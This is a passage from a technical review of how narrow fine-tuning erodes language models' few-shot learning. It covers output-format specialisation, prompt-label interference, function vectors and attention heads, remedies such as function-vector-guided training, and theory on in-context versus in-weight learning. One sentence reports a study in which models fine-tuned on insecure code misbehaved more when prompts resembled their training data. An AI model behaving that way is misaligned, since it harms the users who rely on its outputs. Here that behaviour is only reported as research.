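| TriviaQA, exact answers | 17.58 | 0.03 | 13.63 | 5.19 |
| XSum, word-pair overlap | 6.41 | 0.03 | 1.49 | 0.35 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model translated a sentence into French when asked for German. When asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", and then generated more questions. Exact-match scoring marks that output as a failure, although the model still gave the correct answer.

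With ProMoT, the model translated into German and Romanian far better than the base model did, so training on French had improved its translation more generally. It scored 41.30 BLEU on French, almost as high as the 41.80 it scored after ordinary fine-tuning. But its summaries were still much worse than the base model's.

Further tests on RTE showed that the order of the two stages matters. Performance on TriviaQA fell to 0.75 when Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, and to 0.83 when they used a random soft prompt that they never trained.

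Putting one solved example in each training prompt did not help either, and the TriviaQA score fell to 0.03. Examples in training prompts did protect the translation models of Alves and colleagues, but in RTE every example ended in "True" or "False", so the model could still learn to give one of those answers without using the examples.

Training on two tasks together helped more. When the researchers trained mT5 on both RTE and French translation without a soft prompt, it scored 15.76 on TriviaQA. No single output format suits both tasks, so the model had to use the prompt to tell them apart. Even so, German translation fell to 0.88 BLEU and XSum to 0.44, so two formats were not enough to keep the model flexible in general. With a separate soft prompt for each task, German translation rose to 18.83 and XSum to 4.50.

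### Whether the result depends on a weak model

The model in these experiments, mT5, is old, and its few-shot scores were low before fine-tuning. Its base score of 3.97 BLEU means it could barely translate into German from one example, so it had little ability to lose. It was also pretrained to fill gaps in text, whereas most current models are pretrained to continue it.

Wang and colleagues' other tests weaken this objection. T5 XXL, a related model trained mainly on English, scored 34.15 on TriviaQA before training on RTE and 0.02 after. With ProMoT, the score after training was 33.86. So a higher starting score did not prevent the collapse in a model of the same design.

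PaLM 8B, which does continue text, lost much less. After training on French translation, its TriviaQA score fell from 44.69 to 37.09. Its score for translation into German fell from 23.85 to 3.77. The base model was reasonably good at German, so a low starting score is unlikely to explain this second loss. ProMoT reduced both losses, with scores of 42.11 on TriviaQA and 19.33 on German translation. The researchers tested no model above 15 billion weights.

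The amount of pretraining may also matter. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. The early copies depended heavily on test prompts having the same layout as the fine-tuning prompts. Later copies handled instructions in a different layout better.

*CLSGen* (2026) reports a similar failure. A model trained only to classify texts had almost lost the ability to generate text after 11 passes through the data. Most of its outputs were meaningless, which is worse than a sensible answer in the wrong format and suggests that long training can do deeper damage.

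Small differences in format can also produce misleading scores. *SAME* (2026) follows an image-and-text model trained on one task after another. Its accuracy on science questions dropped sharply after it trained on a task whose answers were mostly in lower case, then rebounded after the next task. The model had become more likely to answer in lower case, but the science questions required the correct capitals. Because its accuracy recovered after training on an unrelated task, the model probably hadn't lost its knowledge of science.

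### Losses within a single format

Format specialisation cannot easily explain why a model gets worse at using examples when the output format stays the same. In the formality tests by Stap and colleagues, the model had to produce a German sentence both before and after fine-tuning, but afterwards it followed the examples' choice between *du* and *Sie* less often. In their label tests, He and Hu compared only the probabilities of the two allowed labels and still found a weaker response to the examples.

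In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at both kinds of loss in Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of the model on five tasks, two that required writing text and three that required choosing a label. Models trained to choose labels usually failed when they had to write text, much as mT5 did. Format specialisation seemed less important in other combinations of training and test tasks.

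The fine-tuned models also gained little from examples on the task they had trained on, and often did worse with examples than without. On the label tasks, Yang and colleagues counted only the probabilities of the allowed labels, so a badly formatted answer could not lower the score. Better scores without examples explain part of the smaller gain, but they cannot explain why adding examples made some scores fall.

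Lee and colleagues studied an even simpler case, linear attention models in which every answer is a single number, so the models had no other output format to switch to. After they fine-tuned all of a model's weights on one rule, it made larger errors on examples of the opposite rule than a model in which they had trained only the value matrix.

Wang and colleagues define format broadly, including the language of the output, its typical length and style, and its punctuation and capitalization. By that definition, writing French instead of German is a format error, and a preference for *Sie* over *du* could count as one too. A broader definition covers more of the losses but is less useful for predicting which abilities will survive. A narrow definition, such as a fixed set of allowed answers, allows clearer predictions, but while it explains mT5's behavior on RTE well, it explains most of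 the losses in translation poorly.

### When a test prompt resembles the training prompts

Recent experiments suggest that the format of the prompt matters as well as the format of the answer. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained three base models to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a single letter. Some copies saw the questions under the labels "Question" and "Answer", and others under "Problem" and "Result". They then fine-tuned each copy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, using either the same labels or the other pair. Finally, they retested each copy on the multiple-choice questions with their original labels and counted how often it still replied with a letter.

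| Model | Labels for multiple choice | Mathematics with the same labels | Mathematics with the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Question/Answer | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Question/Answer | 44.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Question/Answer | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Problem/Result | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Problem/Result | 82.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Problem/Result | 88.4% | 96.1% |

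The other labels protected the old behaviour without stopping the models from learning the mathematics, which they did in every case. The interference occurred under the labels used for the mathematics instead. Qwen3-4B, for instance, learned multiple choice under "Question" and "Answer", then mathematics under "Problem" and "Result". It still gave a letter almost every time under the first pair of labels, but under the second pair the rate fell from nearly 100% to 13.3%.

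Ren and colleagues explain this with an estimate of how one training step changes the model's confidence in a different answer. Let g be the push on the token scores from the earlier calculation, and h the model's final vector for the prompt so far. If u is the token the model trains on and o is the answer being observed, then

change in log P(o) ≈ η (g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u) + a second term that works through the earlier layers

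On a multiple-choice question, g_o is slightly negative for words that might begin a worked solution, such as "To". Training on mathematics makes those words more likely, so the first product is slightly negative. The second product is usually positive, so the probability of the answer letter falls slightly. These small decreases add up over thousands of steps, which Ren and colleagues call erosion. Changing the labels weakened both the match between the pushes and the similarity of the internal vectors.

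This differs somewhat from Wang and colleagues' account of a strong signal at the very start of training. If a few large early errors had caused most of the damage, ignoring the largest errors should have prevented most of it. Ren and colleagues tested this by training the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B on 50,000 mathematics problems from another collection. Ordinary training raised the share of multiple-choice replies that broke the requested format from 11.4% to 63.7%. When they left out training tokens with very large errors, the share still rose to 55.1%.

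The two studies agree in other ways. After the further fine-tuning, more than half of Qwen3-4B's replies put the answer in a box, as the new training data did. But when Ren and colleagues extracted the chosen letter from each reply, whatever its format, accuracy had barely changed, from 69.4% to 68.1%. The model had mostly kept its knowledge and changed how it presented an answer.

A shared format protected CB in Wang and colleagues' results, but shared labels made the damage worse in Ren and colleagues' results. These findings are consistent because the tests shared different things with the training data. CB shared its answers, so the answers the model had learned to give still fit. The multiple-choice questions shared only the labels around the text, which led the model to write solutions when the right reply was one letter. Damage should therefore be greatest when a prompt looks like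 the training prompts but needs a different kind of answer.

PaLM's results fit this prediction. Its training prompts began by asking for a translation from English to French, and a request for German changes only one word. Performance on translation into German fell by 84%, while performance on trivia, where the prompts look quite different, fell by 17%. In a very different setting, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved more when a question was laid out like their training data.

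The mT5 results fit less well, since that model output "True" for prompts that looked nothing like RTE. Because fine-tuning used only two answers and repeated a small dataset many times, this tendency may have become strong enough to affect every prompt.

Using new labels does not reliably fix the problem either. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on GSM8K. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, followed the multiple-choice format under "Question" and "Answer" 73.2% of the time after training with those same labels, but only 52.6% of the time after training with "Problem" and "Result". Before this training, the model had followed the format more reliably under "Problem" and "Result", and its unknown earlier training may have affected the outcome. The multiple-choice prompts contained no solved examples, so the experiments show how fine-tuning overrides a learned format or a written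 instruction, but not whether a few examples in the prompt would have restored the single-letter replies.

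## When the fine-tuned model infers the wrong task

On the latent-task account, a model first infers the task from its prompt, then carries it out. Fine-tuning could damage either step. A model that writes the formal *Sie* after five examples with the informal *du* may have lost some of its ability to write informal German, or it may have kept that ability but inferred that the prompt calls for formal German. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* that fine-tuning mainly harms the inference step. Their evidence comes from function vectors, which represent the inferred task inside the network.

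### How to extract a function vector

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) developed the method on simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or the French for an English word. A prompt for opposites might read "wet: dry, tall: short, early:". Shuffling the answers gives "wet: short, tall: dry, early:", which no longer shows the task. The method uses both kinds of prompt.

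1. Run the model on a set P of intact prompts for task t. For each attention head h, record its output a_h(p) at the last token of each prompt p, and take the average:

   ā_h(t) = (1/|P|) Σₚ a_h(p)

2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

   effect(h) = P(y | p̃, with a_h replaced by ā_h(t)) − P(y | p̃)

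3. Average this effect over many shuffled prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages. Call this set A. For GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, Todd and colleagues kept ten heads.

4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task:

   v(t) = Σ ā_h(t), over all heads h in A

If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "late" from 0.05 to 0.20, that head has an effect of 0.15 on this prompt. The head must carry some information about the task, because the shuffled prompt contains almost none.

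Researchers test the function vector by adding it to the model's internal vector for the last token, usually about a third of the way through the layers. With no examples in the prompt, adding it raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer with ten examples. The vector had little effect when they added it in the late layers. It seems to specify the task, which the later layers then carry out.

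### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, had been the leading explanation for in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to seven billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Accuracy fell much further without the function-vector heads than without the induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

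Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion partly because some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models above a billion weights lost about as much accuracy as when the same number of random heads were disabled. The choice of measure mattered even more. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and induction heads do affect that more than function-vector heads in most of the 12 models.

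In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in pretraining, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three versions of a three-billion-parameter model: an ordinary one, one enlarged during training by copying layers, and one that runs some of its layers twice. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot scores in all three. But the other two models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the balance varies with how a model is built.

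*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) changed pretraining so that the loss left out tokens an induction head could have predicted. The resulting model copied much less from its context but could still learn tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) suggest that induction heads also help a model recognise the set of possible labels. They separated heads that do this from heads that help the model pick the right label, and the induction heads mostly fell in the first group.

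Most of these tests use short answers that the model cannot copy from the prompt, so they provide little evidence about how well it copies a client's terminology. If fine-tuning disturbed only the function-vector heads, a model might fail to match the style of a medicine leaflet but still copy *Nebenwirkungen* from an example that contains it.

### Four chat models trained on one task after another

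Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of five tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. One sequence contained only sentiment classification tasks, another only summarisation tasks, and a third mixed different kinds. They then tested each model on four other abilities: choosing a plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), answering common-sense questions, following instructions, and counting objects. They ran every test with no examples in the prompt and with five.

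After fine-tuning on the sentiment tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat's average few-shot score fell by 19.60 points, from 46.56 to 26.96, while its zero-shot average fell by only 4.48. Its few-shot score on HellaSwag dropped from 58.95 to 24.21, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Its zero-shot score on HellaSwag dropped much less, from 57.89 to 47.37.

| Model | Sequence | Change in zero-shot average | Change in few-shot average |
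|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Sentiment | −4.48 | −19.60 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Summarisation | −3.35 | −9.48 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Mixed | −3.39 | −12.91 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Sentiment | +2.38 | −4.90 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Summarisation | −5.13 | −12.18 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Mixed | +4.66 | −4.73 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | Sentiment | −5.20 | −8.60 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | Summarisation | −10.70 | −16.26 |
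| Llama-3-8B-chat | Mixed | −10.19 | −12.81 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Sentiment | −0.75 | −5.87 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Summarisation | −5.18 | −12.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mixed | −1.23 | −8.34 |

The few-shot average fell further than the zero-shot average in all 12 cases. Each test had only 190 questions, so the smallest changes in the table could be due to chance, but on HellaSwag the number of correct answers fell from 112 to 46.

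The loss of 19.60 points is not typical of classification training. Another classification sequence, which included question answering, product reviews and ethical judgements, lowered the same model's few-shot average only from 46.56 to 45.53. The five sentiment tasks may have done more harm because they were much more alike. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model also lost 12.91 points after training on the mixed sequence, which was varied too.

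### Overshadowed or erased

Jiang and colleagues argue that the functions a model learned earlier survive fine-tuning, but newly trained ones overshadow them, so the model infers the wrong task.

In a direct test, adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag to the fine-tuned model while it answered HellaSwag questions raised its score by 7.3 points on average. In another test, after the fifth task in a sequence, subtracting the function vector of the task the model had just been trained on raised its HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

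Subtracting a vector gives stronger evidence than adding one. An added vector might supply something the fine-tuned model has lost, but subtracting a different task's vector gives the model no information about HellaSwag. If its score still rises, the model must already have had the ability.

Two other observations support this explanation. First, some scores recovered on their own during further training. In the summarisation sequence, the object-counting score of Llama-2-7B-chat fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% after the fourth. Second, scores tended to fall when a test's function vector moved away from its original direction and to recover when it moved back. The total distance the weights had moved was a much weaker predictor of scores. The object-counting score, which often improved, showed no clear link with its function vector.

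However, the rise from 39.5 to 49.1 on HellaSwag recovered at most about half of the loss from fine-tuning, since all four models had scored at least 57.9 beforehand. Some of the remaining loss could be real damage to the model's ability to do the task.

The 7.3-point gain may also be too high, because Jiang and colleagues tried adding the vector at layers 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and reported the best result. If adding it at any of these layers changed 19 of the 190 answers at random, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the best of five independent tries would show an average gain of about 2.7 points. Choosing the best layer would then explain part of the improvement but probably not all of it. It would be better to choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

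Another difficulty is that function vectors carry more than the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common. In one case, adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites to an open-ended prompt raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, more than that of any other token. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so its vector may have restored the model's tendency to answer in the right format. Researchers could check this by adding the vector of a different multiple-choice task. If that helped just as much, format specialisation would be the better explanation.

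If adding a function vector doesn't restore a fine-tuned model's performance, the cause is also ambiguous. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests Gemma 2-2B on an ABA rule, in which the third item repeats the first. A function vector raised zero-shot accuracy from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% with nine heads disabled that normally read the rule from the vector. A fine-tuned model could therefore have the right vector and still use it poorly.

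The type of fine-tuning probably matters too. Jiang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on only the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The feed-forward layers stayed frozen, so training could not have overwritten what they contribute to a task. The ten most influential heads also changed only slowly during training.

Full fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) updated all the weights of Gemma 3 1B and compared its function vectors before and after. After training on English-to-French translation, the cosine similarity was 0.58, and only three of the original top ten heads were still in the top ten. After training on entailment, the similarity was 0.28, and only two of the original heads were still in the top ten.

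In both cases, the model's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell almost to zero. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so a model that guessed between them would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers, much as mT5 did after training on entailment. The large change in the vectors does not by itself show that the model had lost the underlying ability.

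The subtraction result is good evidence that some of the ability that seemed lost survived fine-tuning. These experiments are not enough to support the broader claim that fine-tuning overshadows old functions instead of erasing them, especially when training updates every weight.

### What this predicts about adding examples

The leaflet German calculation shows what should happen if fine-tuning changes only the model's starting assumption about the task. Before fine-tuning, leaflet style had a probability of 0.1 with no examples, and each example multiplied its odds by five. Suppose training on general text cuts the starting probability to 0.001 and changes nothing else.

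| Examples in the prompt | Leaflet style, before fine-tuning | Leaflet style, after fine-tuning | *Nebenwirkungen*, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 7 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Fine-tuning divided the model's odds of inferring the right task by 111, and three examples multiply them by 125, so the fine-tuned model with three examples has about the same odds as the base model with none. A user could therefore offset the effect of fine-tuning by adding about three examples to every prompt, and adding more would never make the translation worse.

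This simple version does not fit Jiang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-chat. Five examples raised its average score by 4.3 points before fine-tuning but lowered it by 10.8 points after fine-tuning on the sentiment tasks. The other three models gained 5.7 to 13.2 points from examples before the same training and 2.2 to 8.0 points after it. A lower starting probability could explain smaller gains, but not why examples lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score.

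Fine-tuning must also be able to change how much each example counts. If each example multiplied the odds of leaflet style by 1.5, five examples would raise its probability from 0.001 to just 0.008, and the model would need 18 examples to get past 0.5. If the factor were below one, each example would make leaflet style less likely. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that training had tied the inference from examples too closely to the new task.

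Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing a model with different numbers of examples. If r is the factor for each example and k is the number of examples,

log odds(k) = log odds(0) + k log r

A lower starting probability moves this line down without changing its slope. If the examples influence the model less, the line becomes flatter, and if the model treats them as evidence for the wrong task, the line slopes downwards.

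Researchers could use function vectors to look for the same change inside the network. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked a model's attention so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time. The function vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of the resulting single-example vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. When some examples fitted several tasks and others fitted only one, the attention heads gave more weight to the unambiguous ones. Comparing the single-example vectors and their weights before and after fine-tuning would show whether the examples carried different information afterward or just received less attention.

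More examples could also do harm if they strengthened heads that work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found such heads in three small Pythia models that had not been fine-tuned. On tasks where the model had to infer a numerical rule from four examples, disabling these heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, the effects of the supporting and opposing heads almost exactly cancelled out. A small change from fine-tuning could then make either group outweigh the other, but Wang did not test this.

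The hallucinations that Alves and colleagues counted look like cases where the model inferred the wrong task, since copying the source sentence or an example is doing the wrong task competently. But they were rare, so if this explanation is right, the model inferred the wrong task only for certain prompts.

### Training that preserves the function vector

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, function-vector-guided training, adds two penalties to the usual loss:

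loss = −log P(y | x) + α₁ L_FV + α₂ L_KL

They set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0.08. The first penalty keeps the important heads close to their earlier behaviour:

L_FV = Σ ‖a_h(x; old model) − a_h(x; new model)‖², over the ten heads in A

The old model is the model as it was just before training on the current task. If a head gives the same output for training input x as it did in the old model, it adds nothing to the penalty.

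The second penalty compares two probability distributions over the next token:

L_KL = KL[ P(· | x; new model) ‖ P(· | x; old model with v added at layer 9) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Adding v, the function vector for the task being trained, lets the old model perform that task to some extent without further training. The penalty therefore encourages the new model to build on functions it already has, which reduces the need for a competing one.

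On Llama-2-7B-chat, the two penalties raised few-shot performance by 17.52 points and zero-shot performance by 5.44. These are averages over four task sequences and four training methods, including ordinary LoRA and elastic weight consolidation. The table shows few-shot results for LoRA on three of the sequences, averaged over six tests. The original model scored 54.43 on these tests. The last column gives Jiang and colleagues' results for a simpler remedy, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

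| Sequence | LoRA | With both penalties | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 27.71 | 53.24 | 44.26 |
| Summarisation | 30.94 | 49.91 | 41.29 |
| Mixed | 37.23 | 53.01 | 47.18 |

After fine-tuning on the sentiment tasks, the penalties brought the few-shot score back to within about a point of the original. The model still learned the sentiment tasks, with its score on them rising from 83.80 to 85.50. On a longer benchmark called TRACE, however, adding the penalties to elastic weight consolidation lowered the score on the trained tasks by 8.77 points. Llama 3 and Mistral had usually lost less few-shot ability to begin with, and in most cases they also gained less from the method.

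These results show that the method works on these tests, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Weight averaging does not use function vectors, yet it achieved 55% to 65% of the same improvement. Any method that keeps a model near its starting point may help to some degree. Applying the first penalty to ten randomly chosen heads would show how much the choice of heads matters, but Jiang and colleagues do not report this test.

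They also did not train any model mainly to translate. It is hard to predict whether the penalties would preserve a translation model's response to five examples with *du*, because both penalties use the training inputs, which contain no solved examples. Few-shot scores still improved in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so stabilising the heads on plain inputs must have carried over to prompts with examples.

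## Why training without examples moves a model from its context to its weights

Most fine-tuning prompts contain no solved examples. In translation data, for instance, each item is an instruction, one sentence and its translation. Learning from examples in the prompt cannot lower the loss on such data, but storing the task in the weights can. This explains why fine-tuning would not improve the model's use of examples, but not why it would damage an ability the model already has. Researchers have studied that question in small transformers that can be trained from scratch many times, and in a model simple enough to solve with algebra.

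### Data that makes a model use its context

Language models learn from examples in their prompts although nobody designs their training for it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause in the training data. They trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth for the model to label.

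Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, it could also copy the answer, because the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. In the others, the characters were random.

Two tests showed whether a model had learned to use its context or its weights. In the first, the prompt contained two characters that were new to the model, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so the model could get the right label only from the context. In the second, the final character did not appear earlier in the prompt, so the model had to rely on what its weights stored.

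As the number of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the models did better on the first test and worse on the second. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and a large number of characters. It also became stronger when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when the drawings of a character varied more. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned to use the context when trained on the same data.

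Most of the transformers learned one method at the expense of the other. The exceptions were trained on data in which a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the first. These models memorised the common characters and still used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly this pattern, and words are also bursty. A drug's name is rare in general but may appear twenty times in its own leaflet, so a model that uses earlier text will predict it better.

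### How the ability fades

Chan and colleagues stopped most of their training runs at around 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. The model could solve every sequence by copying from the context, yet in-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared as the model came to rely on information stored in its weights. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed this change.

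Adding layers made no consistent difference, but wider models and models trained on more characters lost in-context learning more slowly. With the total number of drawings fixed at 256,000, in-context learning was stronger and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with word vectors from LLaMA models, but they did not test a full language model.

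A penalty on large weights stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as the models were trained, although they memorised very little. The penalty helped when it applied to the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to memorised information, or to the network that encoded the drawings, but not when it applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that memorised answers compete with in-context learning for space inside the model.

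It is less clear why the model comes to rely on memorised labels when copying from the context also gives the right answer. The 2023 paper suggests that softmax is responsible, because it always leaves some attention on the wrong drawings. Copying therefore keeps a small error that a memorised label can avoid. The researchers did not test this idea.

### A strategy that uses both

Two years later, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the change inside a smaller network. The network had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and each sequence contained only two labelled drawings before the final one.

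The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The network still copied its answer from the prompt, but it chose the label it had memorised for that character. Suppose character X had the label 24 during training and Y had 25, and a test prompt swaps them. Early in training, the network followed the prompt and gave X the label 25. Later it answered 24, which the prompt gave as Y's label. If the memorised label was missing from the prompt, the network did little better than chance.

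A translation model could similarly copy a term from the prompt only when it was already likely to choose that term. Its terminology score would then be high on a glossary of familiar terms but low on a glossary of terms that a client had just invented.

The change happened almost entirely in the first layer. An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. During training, the first-layer heads stopped doing this and attended to the current token instead. The second-layer heads, which copied labels to the output, hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues put the final version of the second layer into copies of the network saved earlier in training, those copies behaved much as before.

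Sharing the second layer also helped in-context learning to form. When labels changed with every sequence, the network could solve the task only by using the context, and it got stuck when trained from scratch. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the trained second layer of a network that had converged to the hybrid strategy.

In another experiment, which comes closer to fine-tuning, the researchers first trained a network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched to bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched after the hybrid strategy had fully formed. Adding useful context to the data late in training may therefore not be enough to change a settled strategy.

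They also found that in-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the same drawing of a character as the query, rather than a different drawing of that character as in ordinary bursty sequences. It showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model either. A closer match makes copying from the prompt more accurate, which removes the advantage of relying on memory.

### Why the best solution can ignore the examples

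The fading is less mysterious once one works out which answers minimise the training loss. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, do this for tasks that are simple rules with numbers. A task is a list of numbers β, and the answer to an input x is the dot product β·x plus a little noise. If the training data contains only the tasks β₁ to β_T, the lowest possible training loss comes from

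prediction = Σₜ pₜ (βₜ·x), with pₜ proportional to exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)² / 2ε²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the examples in the prompt, and ε² is the variance of the noise. The formula gives a training task more weight the better it fits the examples, and gives no weight to tasks that were absent from training.

Suppose the only training tasks were y = x and y = 3x, with a noise variance of 0.1, and the examples in a new prompt map 1 to 2.5 and 2 to 5. The formula gives y = 3x. A method that allows any slope would estimate about 2.45, which is much closer to the true slope of 2.5. This second method is the useful kind of in-context learning, but it has a higher loss on the training tasks.

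Turnbull and Simon argue that models find the general method first because it is simpler. Estimating the answer from one example takes a product of three quantities (the example's input, its answer and the new input), while recognising one of a fixed list of tasks takes products of many more. In kernel regression, a method that fits weights to fixed features of the data, they show that the model learns simple products first and more complicated ones as the data grows, so error on new tasks falls and later rises again. In transformers, they substantially delayed memorisation by removing the more complicated statistical patterns among the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks the same.

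Narrow fine-tuning is the extreme case of this formula. With only one training task, p₁ is always 1, so the best prediction is β₁·x regardless of any examples in the training prompts. This may partly explain why including an example in each training prompt did not protect mT5 when every answer was "True" or "False".

### What carries over to fine-tuning

A typical fine-tuning set has almost all the properties that favoured memory in these experiments. It repeats one task thousands of times with a fixed relation between input and output, and nothing earlier in the prompt helps with the answer. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall of in-context learning with a model that switches between a predictor based on memory and one based on the context. It also reports that fine-tuning a large language model on different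 collections of prompts can produce similar behaviour.

The same reasoning could explain why ordinary text protected the translation models of Stap and colleagues. They kept the paragraphs of that text whole, and names and terms recur within a paragraph, so part of the training still rewarded the model for using earlier text. Nobody has tested this explanation. Shuffling the sentences among the paragraphs would test it, because the text would stay the same but most of the repetition within each paragraph would disappear.

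However, the ability faded much more slowly in the small transformers, over millions of steps on data where it still helped. Fine-tuned language models have lost some of this ability within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, on data where it did not help at all. Slow competition between two working strategies is therefore unlikely to explain the fastest losses.

### One attention layer, solved exactly

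Lee and colleagues study this second situation, in which a model that can already learn from examples trains on prompts without any. Their tasks are again lists of numbers. A task θ and an input x each contain d numbers, and the answer y is θ·x, with or without noise. In the simplest case, the numbers in x are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The model is a single linear attention layer, with a value matrix V and a merged query and key matrix Q. Leaving out the entries that stay at zero, its prediction for a new input x after n examples is

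prediction = (1/(n + 1)) Σⱼ (v·xⱼ + u yⱼ)(q + xⱼᵀMx)

The sum covers the n examples and the new input, whose unknown answer is set to 0. The first bracket is what position j contributes, with v and u taken from the value matrix. The second bracket is the attention that position j receives, with q and M taken from Q.

In pretraining, the model minimises its squared error on prompts with examples, averaged over random tasks. If those prompts are long, the solution is v = 0, u = 1 and q = 0, and M is the identity matrix, so xⱼᵀMx is just xⱼ·x. The formula becomes

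prediction = (1/(n + 1)) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·x)

Each example contributes its answer, weighted by how well its input matches the new one. As the number of examples grows, the prediction approaches θ·x for any task θ. With no examples, the only term left is the new input with its answer of 0, so the model always predicts zero. Zero is the best prediction in this case because the pretraining tasks average to zero and x alone gives no information about which task applies.

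Fine-tuning then uses prompts with no examples, all from one task θ₀. On these prompts the formula reduces to

prediction = (v·x)(q + xᵀMx)

The prediction can equal θ₀·x for every input only if the second bracket is constant. With the pretrained M, the bracket is x·x, the squared length of the input, which varies. If all the weights can change, the optimal solution therefore sets M to zero, with v = wθ₀ and q = 1/w for some positive number w. This removes the remaining zero-shot error, but it also removes the model's comparison of the new input with the examples.

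The effect on a prompt with examples is easy to see:

prediction = (1/(n + 1)) [θ₀·x + Σⱼ (θ₀·xⱼ + yⱼ/w)], now summed over the examples only

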